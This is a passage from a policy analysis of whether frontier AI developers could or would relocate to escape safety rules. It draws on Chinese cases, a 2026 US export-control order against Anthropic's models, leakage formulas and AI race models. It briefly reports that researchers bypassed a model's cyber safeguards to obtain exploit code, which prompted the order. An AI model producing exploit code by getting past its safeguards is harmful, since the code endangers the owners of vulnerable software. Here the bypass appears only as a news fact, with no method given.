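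| March 2026 | The Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred Manus's two main founders from leaving China |
| April 2026 | The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it |

Meta said the sale had complied with the law. By the time of the order, Manus had a Singapore headquarters, an American owner and no Chinese customers, but China still claimed authority over the sale. China could apply pressure in practice because the founders were in the country and had built the product there.

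China had asserted this kind of control in 2020, when it added recommendation algorithms to the technologies that companies need permission to export, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. Undoing a completed acquisition is much harder than refusing permission in advance, because Meta had already seen the code. The order may matter more as a warning to other founders. Some will stay in China, and others may decide to leave earlier, before they have built anything there that the government would want to keep.

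HeyGen, which makes videos with AI-generated presenters, left China earlier. It started in Shenzhen in 2020, moved to Los Angeles, and reportedly asked its Chinese investors to sell their shares to Americans. Benchmark led a $60 million investment in the company in 2024. HeyGen and Manus both moved their headquarters and key staff, while Moonshot and Alibaba did not. But HeyGen and Manus were small companies that made products and did not train frontier models, and they gained in large part by getting access to American money.

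### How chips and capital compare with the cost of safety rules

The sums at stake in these moves were far larger than most published estimates of what it costs to comply with a technology law.

| What the money is for | Amount |
|---|---|
| ByteDance's planned chips in Malaysia | Over $2.5 billion |
| Moonshot's abandoned deal in Indonesia | $150 million |
| Benchmark's investment round in Manus | $75 million |
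| Complying with the GDPR, large companies | Up to $70 million |
| Complying with the GDPR, small and medium-sized companies | $1.7 million |
| Complying with the EU AI Act, startups' own estimates | €160,000–€330,000 |

This comparison is rough because the first two figures are prices rather than benefits, and the compliance figures come from surveys that don't measure the duties that now apply to frontier models. Still, a company that agrees to pay $150 million for computing presumably expects to gain at least that much from it. Testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities probably costs far more than €330,000, but even a safety law that cost a developer $100 million a year would add only 4% of the price of ByteDance's planned hardware.

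Delay may matter more than money in developers' decisions about where to train. Losing overseas computing could add six months or more to each of Moonshot's release cycles. A requirement to publish a safety plan and report incidents should add far less. The Chinese case suggests that if a government required a license for each training run inside its own country, and the license took six months to obtain, developers would rent computers abroad within months without moving their researchers.

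Developers leaving because of a safety rule would still need somewhere suitable to go. Export controls left Chinese developers short of advanced chips, which gave them a reason both to leave and to choose places that had those chips. A safety rule gives developers a reason to leave but no reason to choose a particular destination, and if their own country has plenty of chips, their need for computing is a reason to stay.

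### Did anyone leave to avoid China's own AI rules?

China has regulated generative AI since August 2023. Companies that offer it to the public must keep its output in line with "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers are acceptable. By the end of 2024, the authorities had registered 302 services.

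These rules are more about political control than preventing catastrophes, but they are a real burden, and a founder might want to escape them. Moving would rarely help, because these are place-of-sale rules. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and products that companies don't offer there. Manus escaped the rules by giving up Chinese users, which it could have done without moving anyone.

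A little evidence suggests that the rules influenced small companies. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Chinese AI startups were moving to Singapore, and mentioned China's tight regulation as one consideration, alongside investors, customers and access to chips. One of those startups, the video company Tabcut, moved from Hangzhou after struggling to raise money. Founders may play down regulation as a motive, because publicly criticizing the Chinese government's rules is risky for anyone with family or business in the country.

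No leading Chinese developer seems to have left because of the rules. Alibaba and ByteDance registered their chatbots and kept their researchers in China. The generative AI rules had been in force for about 20 months when companies began moving training to Southeast Asia in April 2025, the same month that the supply of chips changed.

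## Whether a leading AI company could leave the United States

China undid the sale of Manus to prevent Americans from acquiring the startup's technology. No frontier developer is known to have tried to leave the United States. If one did, the US government would probably use export controls first. It has used them since 2022 to keep advanced chips from China, and in June 2026 it used them on an American frontier developer.

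### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations, for finding flaws in their own software. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to both. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

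Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (Stanciuc, 2026) incorrectly says that only users outside the United States lost access.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 12 | The Commerce Department requires a license for any foreign access to the two models, and Anthropic disables them |
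| June 23 | An American customer with employees in Canada sues to overturn the order |
| June 26 | The department exempts "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign employees, for Mythos 5 only |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available worldwide again |

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same exploit code, including one of its own small models and a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this. Undersecretary Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau (BIS), defended the government's decision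 in Congress, saying it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. It promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards) quickly, and set aside computing for government research. The promises partly formalized testing that Anthropic had already been doing with the government for nearly two years. Still, in 18 days and without passing a law, the federal government secured a promise of outside testing before release, which SB 53 doesn't require.

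A second developer cooperated without a public order. At the government's request, it released its new models on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* identifies OpenAI as the other company whose latest model Washington had blocked or delayed for foreigners.

### Was the order legal?

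The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a license. Lawfare explains that such letters take effect immediately, with no public consultation, and that the department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

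Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the department's two grounds for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows controls when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The order also applied to Canadians and Austrians, which makes that regulation an odd basis for it.

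The bigger legal problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released" to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a chatbot does not involve such a release. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

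The department's case looks weak on this point, even if it replies that a foreign developer can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, by training on the model's answers. Engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code, with much effort, from the version that computers run, yet the rules don't treat showing a foreigner that version as an export. The court may have nothing to decide, because the controls ended a week after the customer sued.

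A company trying to leave the country would have a weaker legal case than Anthropic's customers did. It would have to take its weights along, and the Harvard essay accepts that giving someone access to weights probably releases technology. A court could therefore strike down the June order and still uphold a ban on moving the weights to Vienna. The government would first need to issue a new letter or rule, because the Biden-era control on weights is no longer in force, but the letter to Anthropic shows that it could do so quickly.

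### Austria's invitation

In the European Commission's first response, spokesman Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. He also said the order further illustrated why Europe needed more technological independence.

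Austria went further when its state secretary for digitalization, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, proposing that they explore the "strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He offered legal certainty, market access, capital and compatible values. He did not explain how this could happen and admitted that people would doubt it was possible (Reuters, *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*, 2026).

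The Decoder considered a move by Anthropic unrealistic because the company is patriotic and the Trump administration tends to retaliate, but it saw some leverage for Europe in the revenue that American developers earn there. Anthropic showed no public interest in moving. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that its representative at a European Parliament hearing on July 14, Donny Greenberg, said the company would keep cooperating with the US government to find a more predictable framework for customers. The committee had asked for Anthropic's head of public policy, but Greenberg, a member of the technical staff, came instead. One MEP concluded that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe".

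The Commission mostly sought access to the models. The EU's cybersecurity agency still could not use Mythos despite an earlier invitation, so on July 1 the Commission said it would "intensify" discussions with Anthropic (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026).

Pröll's proposal would have helped Europeans in June only if nearly everything Anthropic needs had moved to Europe along with its headquarters. The order applied to the two models and covered "reexport", which means sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another. If Anthropic had moved its legal seat to Vienna but kept its weights on American servers, the Commerce Department could have given the same order to the cloud companies that own the servers.

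### What a company would have to take with it

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, considers a company that wants to end the US government's influence over it, perhaps because of strict federal rules or because the government is abusing its power. The company would need its chips, money, intellectual property and employees abroad. The president could stop most of this without asking Congress.

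| What the company needs | How the government could stop it | Cost of leaving without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export controls on moving chips out of the country or buying new ones | Too little computing to stay at the frontier |
| Money | Emergency powers to freeze assets and block transactions | No American investors, and no bank that does business in the United States |
| Model weights and trade secrets | Export controls or emergency powers | Staff would have to rebuild from memory |
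| Employees | Few means of stopping individuals | Loss of whoever stays behind |

Shipping chips out of the country is an export even if the company doesn't sell them. To stop the company from moving its money, the president could invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows the government to block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Violating the export rules or the Act is a crime that can lead to prison. Any bank, shipping company or cloud provider that helped could also be prosecuted, so a developer would have to move with almost no outside help.

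It also couldn't do this in secret. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier developer would need to move millions, by Redwood Research's estimate. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the plan. Even if someone carried the weights out on a hard drive, it would be suspicious for a highly capable model to appear abroad without a large training run.

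OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computers and would have to find replacements if they left. Little computing capacity exists outside the United States and China, and a developer that moved its headquarters abroad would lose the exemption for American companies in the November 2026 chip rule.

The US government could try to keep a company from filling new data centers abroad with new chips, which the company might hope to do when today's hardware is out of date in a few years. Nvidia's chips mostly come from factories in Taiwan, but Redwood Research points out that these factories depend on American equipment and software, which the government could threaten to withhold if they supplied the company.

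The legal argument is weakest on emergency powers. The president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, and it isn't obvious that an American company moving to Canada is one. Redwood Research expects courts to read the phrase broadly, as they have before. A recent ruling held that the same law did not authorize President Trump's tariffs, but Redwood argues that tariffs are taxes, whereas stopping a company from leaving would be an outright restriction. That distinction seems right, but the law also bars controls on "informational materials", and a model like Fable arguably qualifies, according to the Harvard essay. Export controls are probably the stronger tool for stopping the transfer of weights, and emergency powers for stopping the transfer of money.

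### Would the government use these powers?

Redwood Research thinks the US government would try to stop a leading AI company from leaving. A frontier developer's departure would dominate the news for weeks, and officials would fear that other companies and investors might follow. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called dominance in AI a "national security imperative". The Biden administration held a similar view, and briefly required some companies to keep at least half their computing in the United States. Stopping a company from leaving is also legally easier than nationalizing it, which would need the consent of Congress.

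The June order is good evidence for this prediction. The administration cut off a new model's entire foreign market three days after its release, over a flaw that the company considered minor. It seems unlikely that the same administration would let the whole company leave. However, it reversed the order within three weeks, and a ban on leaving would have to last as long as the company wanted to leave.

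The most common objection is that the United States may not stop AI developers from leaving, since it already lets a great deal of AI hardware go abroad. The administration has allowed some chip sales to China, and companies are building large data centers in the Gulf.

Redwood Research accepts this as weak evidence that the government might be permissive, but sees important differences. When Nvidia sells a chip abroad, the profits, jobs and taxes stay in the United States, and the buyer comes to rely on an American supplier. A departing developer would take its profits with it. The government can also block chip sales next year, whereas it can't easily bring a company back. This reply is fairly convincing, and it fits what happened in June, when the administration treated a model much more strictly than it had treated many chips.

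The United States might hesitate to punish a company that had moved to an ally such as Britain or Austria. But it has pressed its allies over chip exports to China, and used the threat of sanctions to make European companies comply with its policy on Iran. It could also limit the diplomatic damage by prosecuting the company's leaders and cutting off particular services, such as cloud computing, instead of acting against the host country.

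Courts are a more serious obstacle to the government than Redwood Research allows. Anthropic complied with the June order at once and negotiated, so the government never had to defend the order against the company. A developer determined to leave could prepare a lawsuit in advance, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers, and might well win on some points. But during the case, banks and cloud companies would be reluctant to risk prosecution by helping the developer. If it can't train for a year, it loses its lead even if it wins the case.

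Individuals are much harder to stop. Redwood Research concedes that the measures it describes probably would not prevent researchers from emigrating with their own money, and those who left would keep their knowledge. Mistral's founders had worked for Google DeepMind and Meta, and the US government did not treat the company as a threat. But three years after its founding, Mistral's models still lagged behind American ones, according to Fortune (2026). This suggests that experienced researchers cannot match American developers without comparable computing and capital. Several hundred people leaving one developer together would be a bigger loss and more likely to provoke the government.

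A frontier developer probably could not leave the United States against the government's will and stay at the frontier. That confidence depends on who is president, because a president may choose not to use the government's powers to block a move.

### Slower ways of leaving

Even without leaving the United States entirely, American developers could shift work abroad over several years through steps that look like ordinary business.

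London is the clearest example of US AI companies expanding abroad. Constantin (2026) reports in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* that Anthropic has taken office space there for 800 people, about four times its staff in the city, and that OpenAI has opened its first permanent British office. AI companies signed for 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025, which is about eight times as much per month.

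Politics may have contributed to Anthropic's London expansion. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow certain uses of its AI. *UK targets Anthropic expansion after US defence dispute* (National Technology News) reports that British officials saw an opportunity and drew up proposals for a larger London office and a stock listing in both countries. *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London* (Engadget) gives a similar account, and both articles are based on the Financial Times. *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (Shehadi, 2026) reports a view that the expansion could be a "political signal" to Washington.

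Talent is a better explanation. A property developer quoted by Constantin names talent as the main reason for the boom, and companies that had no dispute with the Pentagon, such as Google and Databricks, are also expanding in London. The June order cannot have contributed to Anthropic's expansion, which was reported before the order.

London offices also give a developer little independence from the US government. A British researcher at Anthropic's London office lost access to Fable 5 on June 12, just as a British researcher in San Francisco did. Staff abroad make a later move easier, since fewer people would have to relocate, but they still depend on weights and computers that the US government can control.

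Data centers could move gradually as well. Redwood Research expects that Washington would resist if developers shifted most of their computing abroad, though the government has supported some foreign projects, and in one case required the foreign partner to invest in the United States in return. Local opposition might also push data centers abroad. On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count cited that month in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. These measures are place-of-development rules that a company can avoid by building in the next county, so they are more likely to move data centers around the United States than out of it. The American share of new computing power was still rising in the first half of 2026, before the votes.

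The government would find it hard to respond to this kind of drift, because no single lease or data center would justify an emergency order, and by the time the total is alarming, much of the work could already be abroad. Redwood Research argues that even a gradual exit would cause a backlash and leave the company entangled with American banks and cloud providers. The point about entanglement is more persuasive than the one about backlash, since the government doesn't seem to have objected to any of the London offices.

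At least one smaller company, the German AI startup Langdock, has moved its legal headquarters from the United States to Europe. Langdock had an American parent company and moved to Germany in 2026. Euronews' *Why this fast-growing German AI start-up is moving its parent company* (2026) reports that the move cost millions and that Langdock made it because it wants to become a "European hyperscaler", or giant cloud provider. The move is the reverse of the "flip" that an investor described in the survey on the EU AI Act.

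Langdock's move is weak evidence about frontier developers. Langdock is a German business that changed the nationality of its parent company, and it doesn't train frontier models, so the US government had little reason to care about the move. The move does show that a European seat can be worth the trouble of moving, even with the AI Act in force. One plausible reason is that European customers want suppliers whose services the US government can't cut off. Fortune (2026) found that European businesses were unsettled in June mainly because a foreign government could cut off systems they used every day, without warning or appeal.

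### What this means for regulation

If the US government can stop AI developers from leaving, Congress has less reason to fear that a strict law will drive them away. The second link of the relocation argument, that developers will move, then fails for federal rules even when a company wants to leave. For example, if a law had a 20% chance of making some developer want to leave, and the government would block nine out of ten such attempts, the chance of losing a developer would be 2% (0.2 × 0.1).

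The same power could make rules based on where a model is developed workable. An American developer might try to avoid a federal license for large training runs by renting computers abroad, as Chinese developers did to get access to chips. But Congress could write the rule to cover American companies wherever they train. The developer could then avoid the rule only by ceasing to be an American company, which is the step the government is best placed to prevent.

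U.S. states don't have this advantage. Export controls don't stop a company from moving from California to Texas, so they didn't make OpenAI's warnings about SB 1047 any less believable. Smaller countries are also in a weaker position. The EU could not keep Mistral by threatening to cut it off from chips that Europe doesn't make. But the United States and China, which host nearly all frontier development, have both shown that they can exert this kind of control.

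Some drawbacks of strict rules would remain. Individual researchers could still leave, investors could put their money elsewhere, and a law that slowed American developers would still help their Chinese rivals catch up. A government that can keep companies from leaving also won't necessarily want to regulate them. An administration that wants to keep developers because it values AI dominance may oppose strict safety rules for the same reason.

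There is also no guarantee that the government will use its power over AI companies for safety. When the June controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). That could mean preventing cyberattacks, but it could equally mean favoring American companies over foreign ones or pressuring a company that had quarreled with the Pentagon. The public evidence doesn't show which of these motives mattered in June. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, but an "is informed" letter isn't such a process.

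If a developer cannot leave the United States to avoid a safety rule, it cannot escape an abusive order that way either. If a future administration demanded that a company remove its safeguards or help with illegal surveillance, the company could refuse and go to court, but it could not realistically continue its work from London. Redwood Research lists democratic backsliding and the misuse of government power among the reasons a company might want to leave, and its argument applies to those reasons as much as to avoiding regulation.

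## What relocation would do to safety worldwide

If a safety rule causes some frontier development to leave a country, whether the world becomes less safe depends on how much of the work moves, how much safer the rule makes the work that stays, and how dangerous the work that moves becomes in its new location.

### How much leakage cancels the gain

Take a unit of frontier development, such as one large training run and the research behind it. Let h be the harm we should expect from it, meaning the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by the damage. Call this h0 before the rule, h1 for work done under the rule, and h2 in the place that work moves to. L is leakage, the share of the work that moves. After the rule, the average harm per unit is:

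(1 − L) × h1 + L × h2

The rule lowers total harm if this is less than h0, which means:

L < (h0 − h1) ÷ (h2 − h1)

This limit matters only if h2 is above h0. If both h1 and h2 are below h0, the world is safer than before even if all the work moves.

| | Slightly worse destination | Much worse destination |
|---|---|---|
| Harm before the rule (h0) | 1 | 1 |
| Harm under the rule (h1) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
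| Harm in the destination (h2) | 1.2 | 3 |
| Break-even leakage | 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 67% | 0.4 ÷ 2.4 = 17% |
| Average harm if 20% of the work moves | 0.72 | 1.08 |

A company that kept its safety practices after moving would be close to the first example. A company that stopped testing once nobody checked, or that moved to data centers foreign spies could easily steal from, would be more like the second.

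Nobody has measured these numbers for frontier AI, but the formula helps identify what people disagree about. Someone who expects 10% of the work to leave can support the rule in both examples without deciding how bad the destination is, but at 40%, their support depends on that judgment.

The rule also has to reduce the danger substantially where it applies. If it barely does, even slight relocation to a more dangerous place cancels the gain. California's testing permit, for example, probably would have done little to reduce the risk of a crash like the one in Tempe.

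Place-of-sale rules help by lowering h2, because a company that moves must still meet the standard for anything it sells back home. If these rules halved h2 in the second example, from 3 to 1.5, break-even leakage would rise from 17% to 44%. The Brussels effect also lowers h2 when companies apply EU rules everywhere.

Work that stops altogether also helps. If the rule ends a share K of the work and nobody replaces it, the limit becomes:

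L < (h0 − (1 − K) × h1) ÷ (h2 − h1)

With K at 10%, break-even leakage rises from 67% to 77% in the first example and from 17% to 19% in the second. This calculation counts only harm, so it leaves out the benefits of the lost work. If a foreign rival does the work instead, the effect on safety is the same as leakage, even though no company moved.

### A rule can backfire without any relocation

A badly aimed rule can make h1 higher than h0. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist company that adapts it, for example for hospitals. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue. If a regulator sets a low safety minimum for the specialist alone, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist has to reach the minimum anyway.

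In a simple version of the model, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the companies split equally, and each company pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, because adding more would raise its costs by more than its revenue, and the product's safety is 1.0. The developer receives 1.0 in revenue and spends 0.25, so its profit is 0.75.

Now the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.9. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist can supply the full 0.9 at a cost of 0.81 and make a small profit on revenue of 0.9. The developer also earns 0.9 and spends nothing. It prefers that to 0.75, so safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

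Laufer and colleagues find that setting suitable minimums for both companies avoids the problem and can leave both better off. They studied a theoretical model, not an actual law, but their result is a good reason not to regulate only the businesses that use frontier models.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is a rare case in which researchers measured how a rule displaced computing. Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to solve numerical puzzles, and the winners receive new coins. The Chinese government called for a crackdown in May, provinces ordered mines to close over the following weeks, and a national ban followed in September.

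The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from 46% in April to zero in July. By the end of August, the American share had risen from 17% to 35% and Kazakhstan's from 8% to 18%. Those increases exaggerate how much mining had moved by then. If 46% of mining stops, a country that had 17% of the old total has 31% of what remains, without adding any machines. The network's total computing power is a better measure. It fell by about half within weeks and took until December to recover.

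Some mining never left China. The centre's estimate for China was zero for two months, then jumped to 22% in September and was still 21% in January 2022. The centre estimates location from miners' internet addresses, which miners can disguise, so it thought many Chinese miners had probably kept working secretly through the summer and later made less effort to hide.

Bitcoin mining also became dirtier. De Vries and colleagues estimated in *Revisiting Bitcoin's Carbon Footprint* (2022) that generating its electricity released an average of 478 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 558 grams in August 2021, an increase of 17%. Miners had lost access to cheap Chinese hydropower and used more natural gas in the United States and coal in Kazakhstan. The estimate assumes that miners use the typical electricity mix where they operate, which not all of them do.

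Under a complete ban, h1 is zero for those who obey, so break-even leakage is h0 ÷ h2. Even if displaced mining was a third dirtier than before, China's ban would have reduced emissions if less than 75% of the lost mining had resumed somewhere, but all of it did. China had other reasons for the ban, including financial risk and its own electricity use, but as a climate policy it seems to have failed.

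Bitcoin mining is unusually prone to leakage, though. The network pays out the same number of coins however many machines are running, so when Chinese miners switched off, the remaining miners earned more and had a reason to expand. Mining machines can also run in a shed with a power supply and a modest internet connection. A frontier developer needs tens of thousands of advanced chips in a few closely connected data centers, which are harder to replace abroad or hide at home. The case is better evidence about the speed of relocation, since the lost computing power took about half a year to return even with portable machines and a strong incentive.

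### When the leader decides the outcome

The leakage formula counts every unit of development equally. That makes sense for harms such as cyberattacks, which attackers can carry out with any sufficiently capable model, but less sense if the first developer to build some very powerful system determines what happens to everyone. In that case, a rule that causes 5% leakage could be disastrous if the 5% is a reckless company that then takes the lead, while one that causes 60% leakage could be harmless if only developers far behind the leaders move.

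Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2013. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its progress is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the most progress builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI does not cause a disaster.

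A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus "enmity" if a rival wins safely. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader can choose a safety level as high as its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, without giving that team a reason to cut corners. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.6. The second team could then win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would be worth about 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so the second team gains nothing by cutting corners. It would gain if the leader chose a higher safety level.

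| Lead | Enmity | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams usually increases the danger, and that teams can be more reckless when they know more about each other's capabilities.

The model has no regulator, but adding one shows that a safety law can raise or lower the chance of disaster depending on which teams it covers. With a lead of 0.3, enmity of 1, and no law, the chance of disaster is 70%. If a law requires a safety of 0.5 but binds only the leader, the second team wins with a safety of about 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the law binds both teams, the second team can't go below 0.5, so the leader can raise its safety to 0.8 and still win, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

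These results depend on the strong assumptions that safety always slows development at a fixed rate, that one winner decides everything, that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, and that each team chooses its level of safety once, knowing how great the danger is. In reality, some safety work also makes a product better, and developers can change course when a rival's model misbehaves.

The model also assumes that the leader already uses its whole lead for safety. If a leader with a lead of 0.3 underestimates the danger and chooses a safety level of only 0.1, a law could raise that level to almost 0.3 without making it lose the race. I think this is the best case for regulating a leader whose rivals the law can't reach.

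### Do rules give away a careful leader's margin?

An estimate in Freedom Frequency puts American developers six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. Opponents of strict rules argue that such rules would use up that lead and leave the frontier to companies under an authoritarian government. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) adds that China already leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and that the slowdown plan would stop American companies from competing in open-weight models. It cites three billion downloads in six months for Alibaba's Qwen. But downloads measure popularity rather than capability, and China gained its open-weight lead while American rules were light.

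Some rules would use up more of the margin than others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) also reports a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A developer that lost all of that help during the wait would progress at about half speed and fall about 30 to 45 days behind. If it built two new models a year, it would lose about two to three months a year.

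A lead of six to nine months would then last between two and four and a half years, if Chinese developers kept their pace and nothing else changed. The loss would be serious but gradual, and it should be slower than this estimate because developers could still use the previous model during the wait.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) is the most thorough reply to the argument about leads. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri says this belief depends on three assumptions, and rejects all of them: that speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers down a lot, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure.

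Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a lead disappears so quickly, a country gains little by giving up safety for it. But the gap has not closed, and a small lead is easier for a rule to eliminate. Losing that lead would matter only if a few months could decide the outcome, as they do in the race model, and Abiri's evidence doesn't settle whether they could.

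Abiri argues that good regulation often helps innovation and that investment flows towards regulated markets. For startups, the evidence on the GDPR suggests the opposite. Abiri has better support from research on environmental rules, including a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. This is a fair answer to concerns about the burden of testing and reporting duties, but not to concerns about a waiting period, which is meant to slow developers down.

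Abiri's argument about security is the most convincing. Adversaries can steal or copy what a country develops, so racing ahead without safeguards also arms its rivals. Abiri worries about cyberattacks and disinformation in the short term, bioweapons later, and eventually systems that nobody can control. Some safety rules therefore protect a country's lead instead of shrinking it. Developers required to guard their models against theft spend some money and time doing so, but a rival that steals a model can catch up overnight.

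Abiri's "Mutually Assured Deregulation" argues that when every country deregulates to get ahead, all of them end up less safe. But that doesn't make it wise for one country to stop deregulating on its own. In the race model, the leader's restraint helps only until it has used up its lead, and after that its rivals must hold back too.

Much of the pressure on American developers comes from other American developers, and a federal law would bind them all. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the industry increasingly agrees that a slowdown may be necessary but that no single company can risk going first. Anthropic's own choice supports this, since Amodei recommended that everyone wait 60 to 90 days but Anthropic adopted only 14 days for itself. A federal rule could therefore make each company much more careful without changing its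 position against its closest competitors, though its lead over Chinese developers would still shrink.

### Playing governments against each other

Companies and governments bargain over the rules, which the leakage formula and the race model take as given. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this bargaining as a game in which a government decides whether to regulate and companies decide whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or tighten enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad. Companies can then leave the market, as Google and Meta did when they left China over censorship.

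When many countries compete for AI companies, a company can use one government's offer to get concessions from another. Lancieri and colleagues say that Mistral partly succeeded in pushing EU rules towards its own interests, and that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator, preventing enforcement of the GDPR. They also say that the Trump administration's January 2025 order, which rescinded several AI safety measures, may encourage companies to shift operations to the United States.

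Bargaining of this kind can reduce safety even when leakage is zero. If developers threaten to leave and a government responds by weakening a rule until it has half its original benefit, h1 rises from 0.6 to 0.8 in the earlier examples. Total harm is the same as if a third of the work had moved to the slightly worse destination (0.67 × 0.6 + 0.33 × 1.2 ≈ 0.8). Bargaining is probably a larger danger than relocation, because few frontier developers have moved and many rules have become weaker.

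Lancieri and colleagues see four possible results:

- Countries keep different rules and put up with some evasion.
- They agree on common rules.
- One large market sets the standard for everyone, as the EU did with USB-C chargers.
- They insist on separate national systems, and companies have to build separate products or abandon some markets.

They expect something close to the last of these, with cooperation on particular subjects, because governments now treat AI as a matter of security and economic independence. That would be bad for common standards, but it would also make relocation harder, because a government that insists on controlling its own chips and data won't easily let a company take them elsewhere. They worry most about harmonization on the companies' terms, in which every country adopts similarly weak rules and no company needs to move.

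### Comparing the remedies

A government that worries about relocation can try to reduce how much work leaves or how dangerous it is after it leaves.

| Remedy | Effect on leakage (L) | Effect on danger abroad (h2) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on selling in a market | Lower, because moving gains little | Lower for models sold there | Misses models that companies use only internally |
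| Conditions on chips and cloud computing | Lower, because destinations lack computing | Lower if suppliers must require safety measures | Smuggling, and resentment in other countries |
| Agreements between states | Lower, because the rules are similar everywhere | Close to h1 | Hard to reach and to verify |

Market-access rules are the easiest to adopt because a large market can impose them alone. But they don't cover internal models, and this gap is becoming more important. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely.

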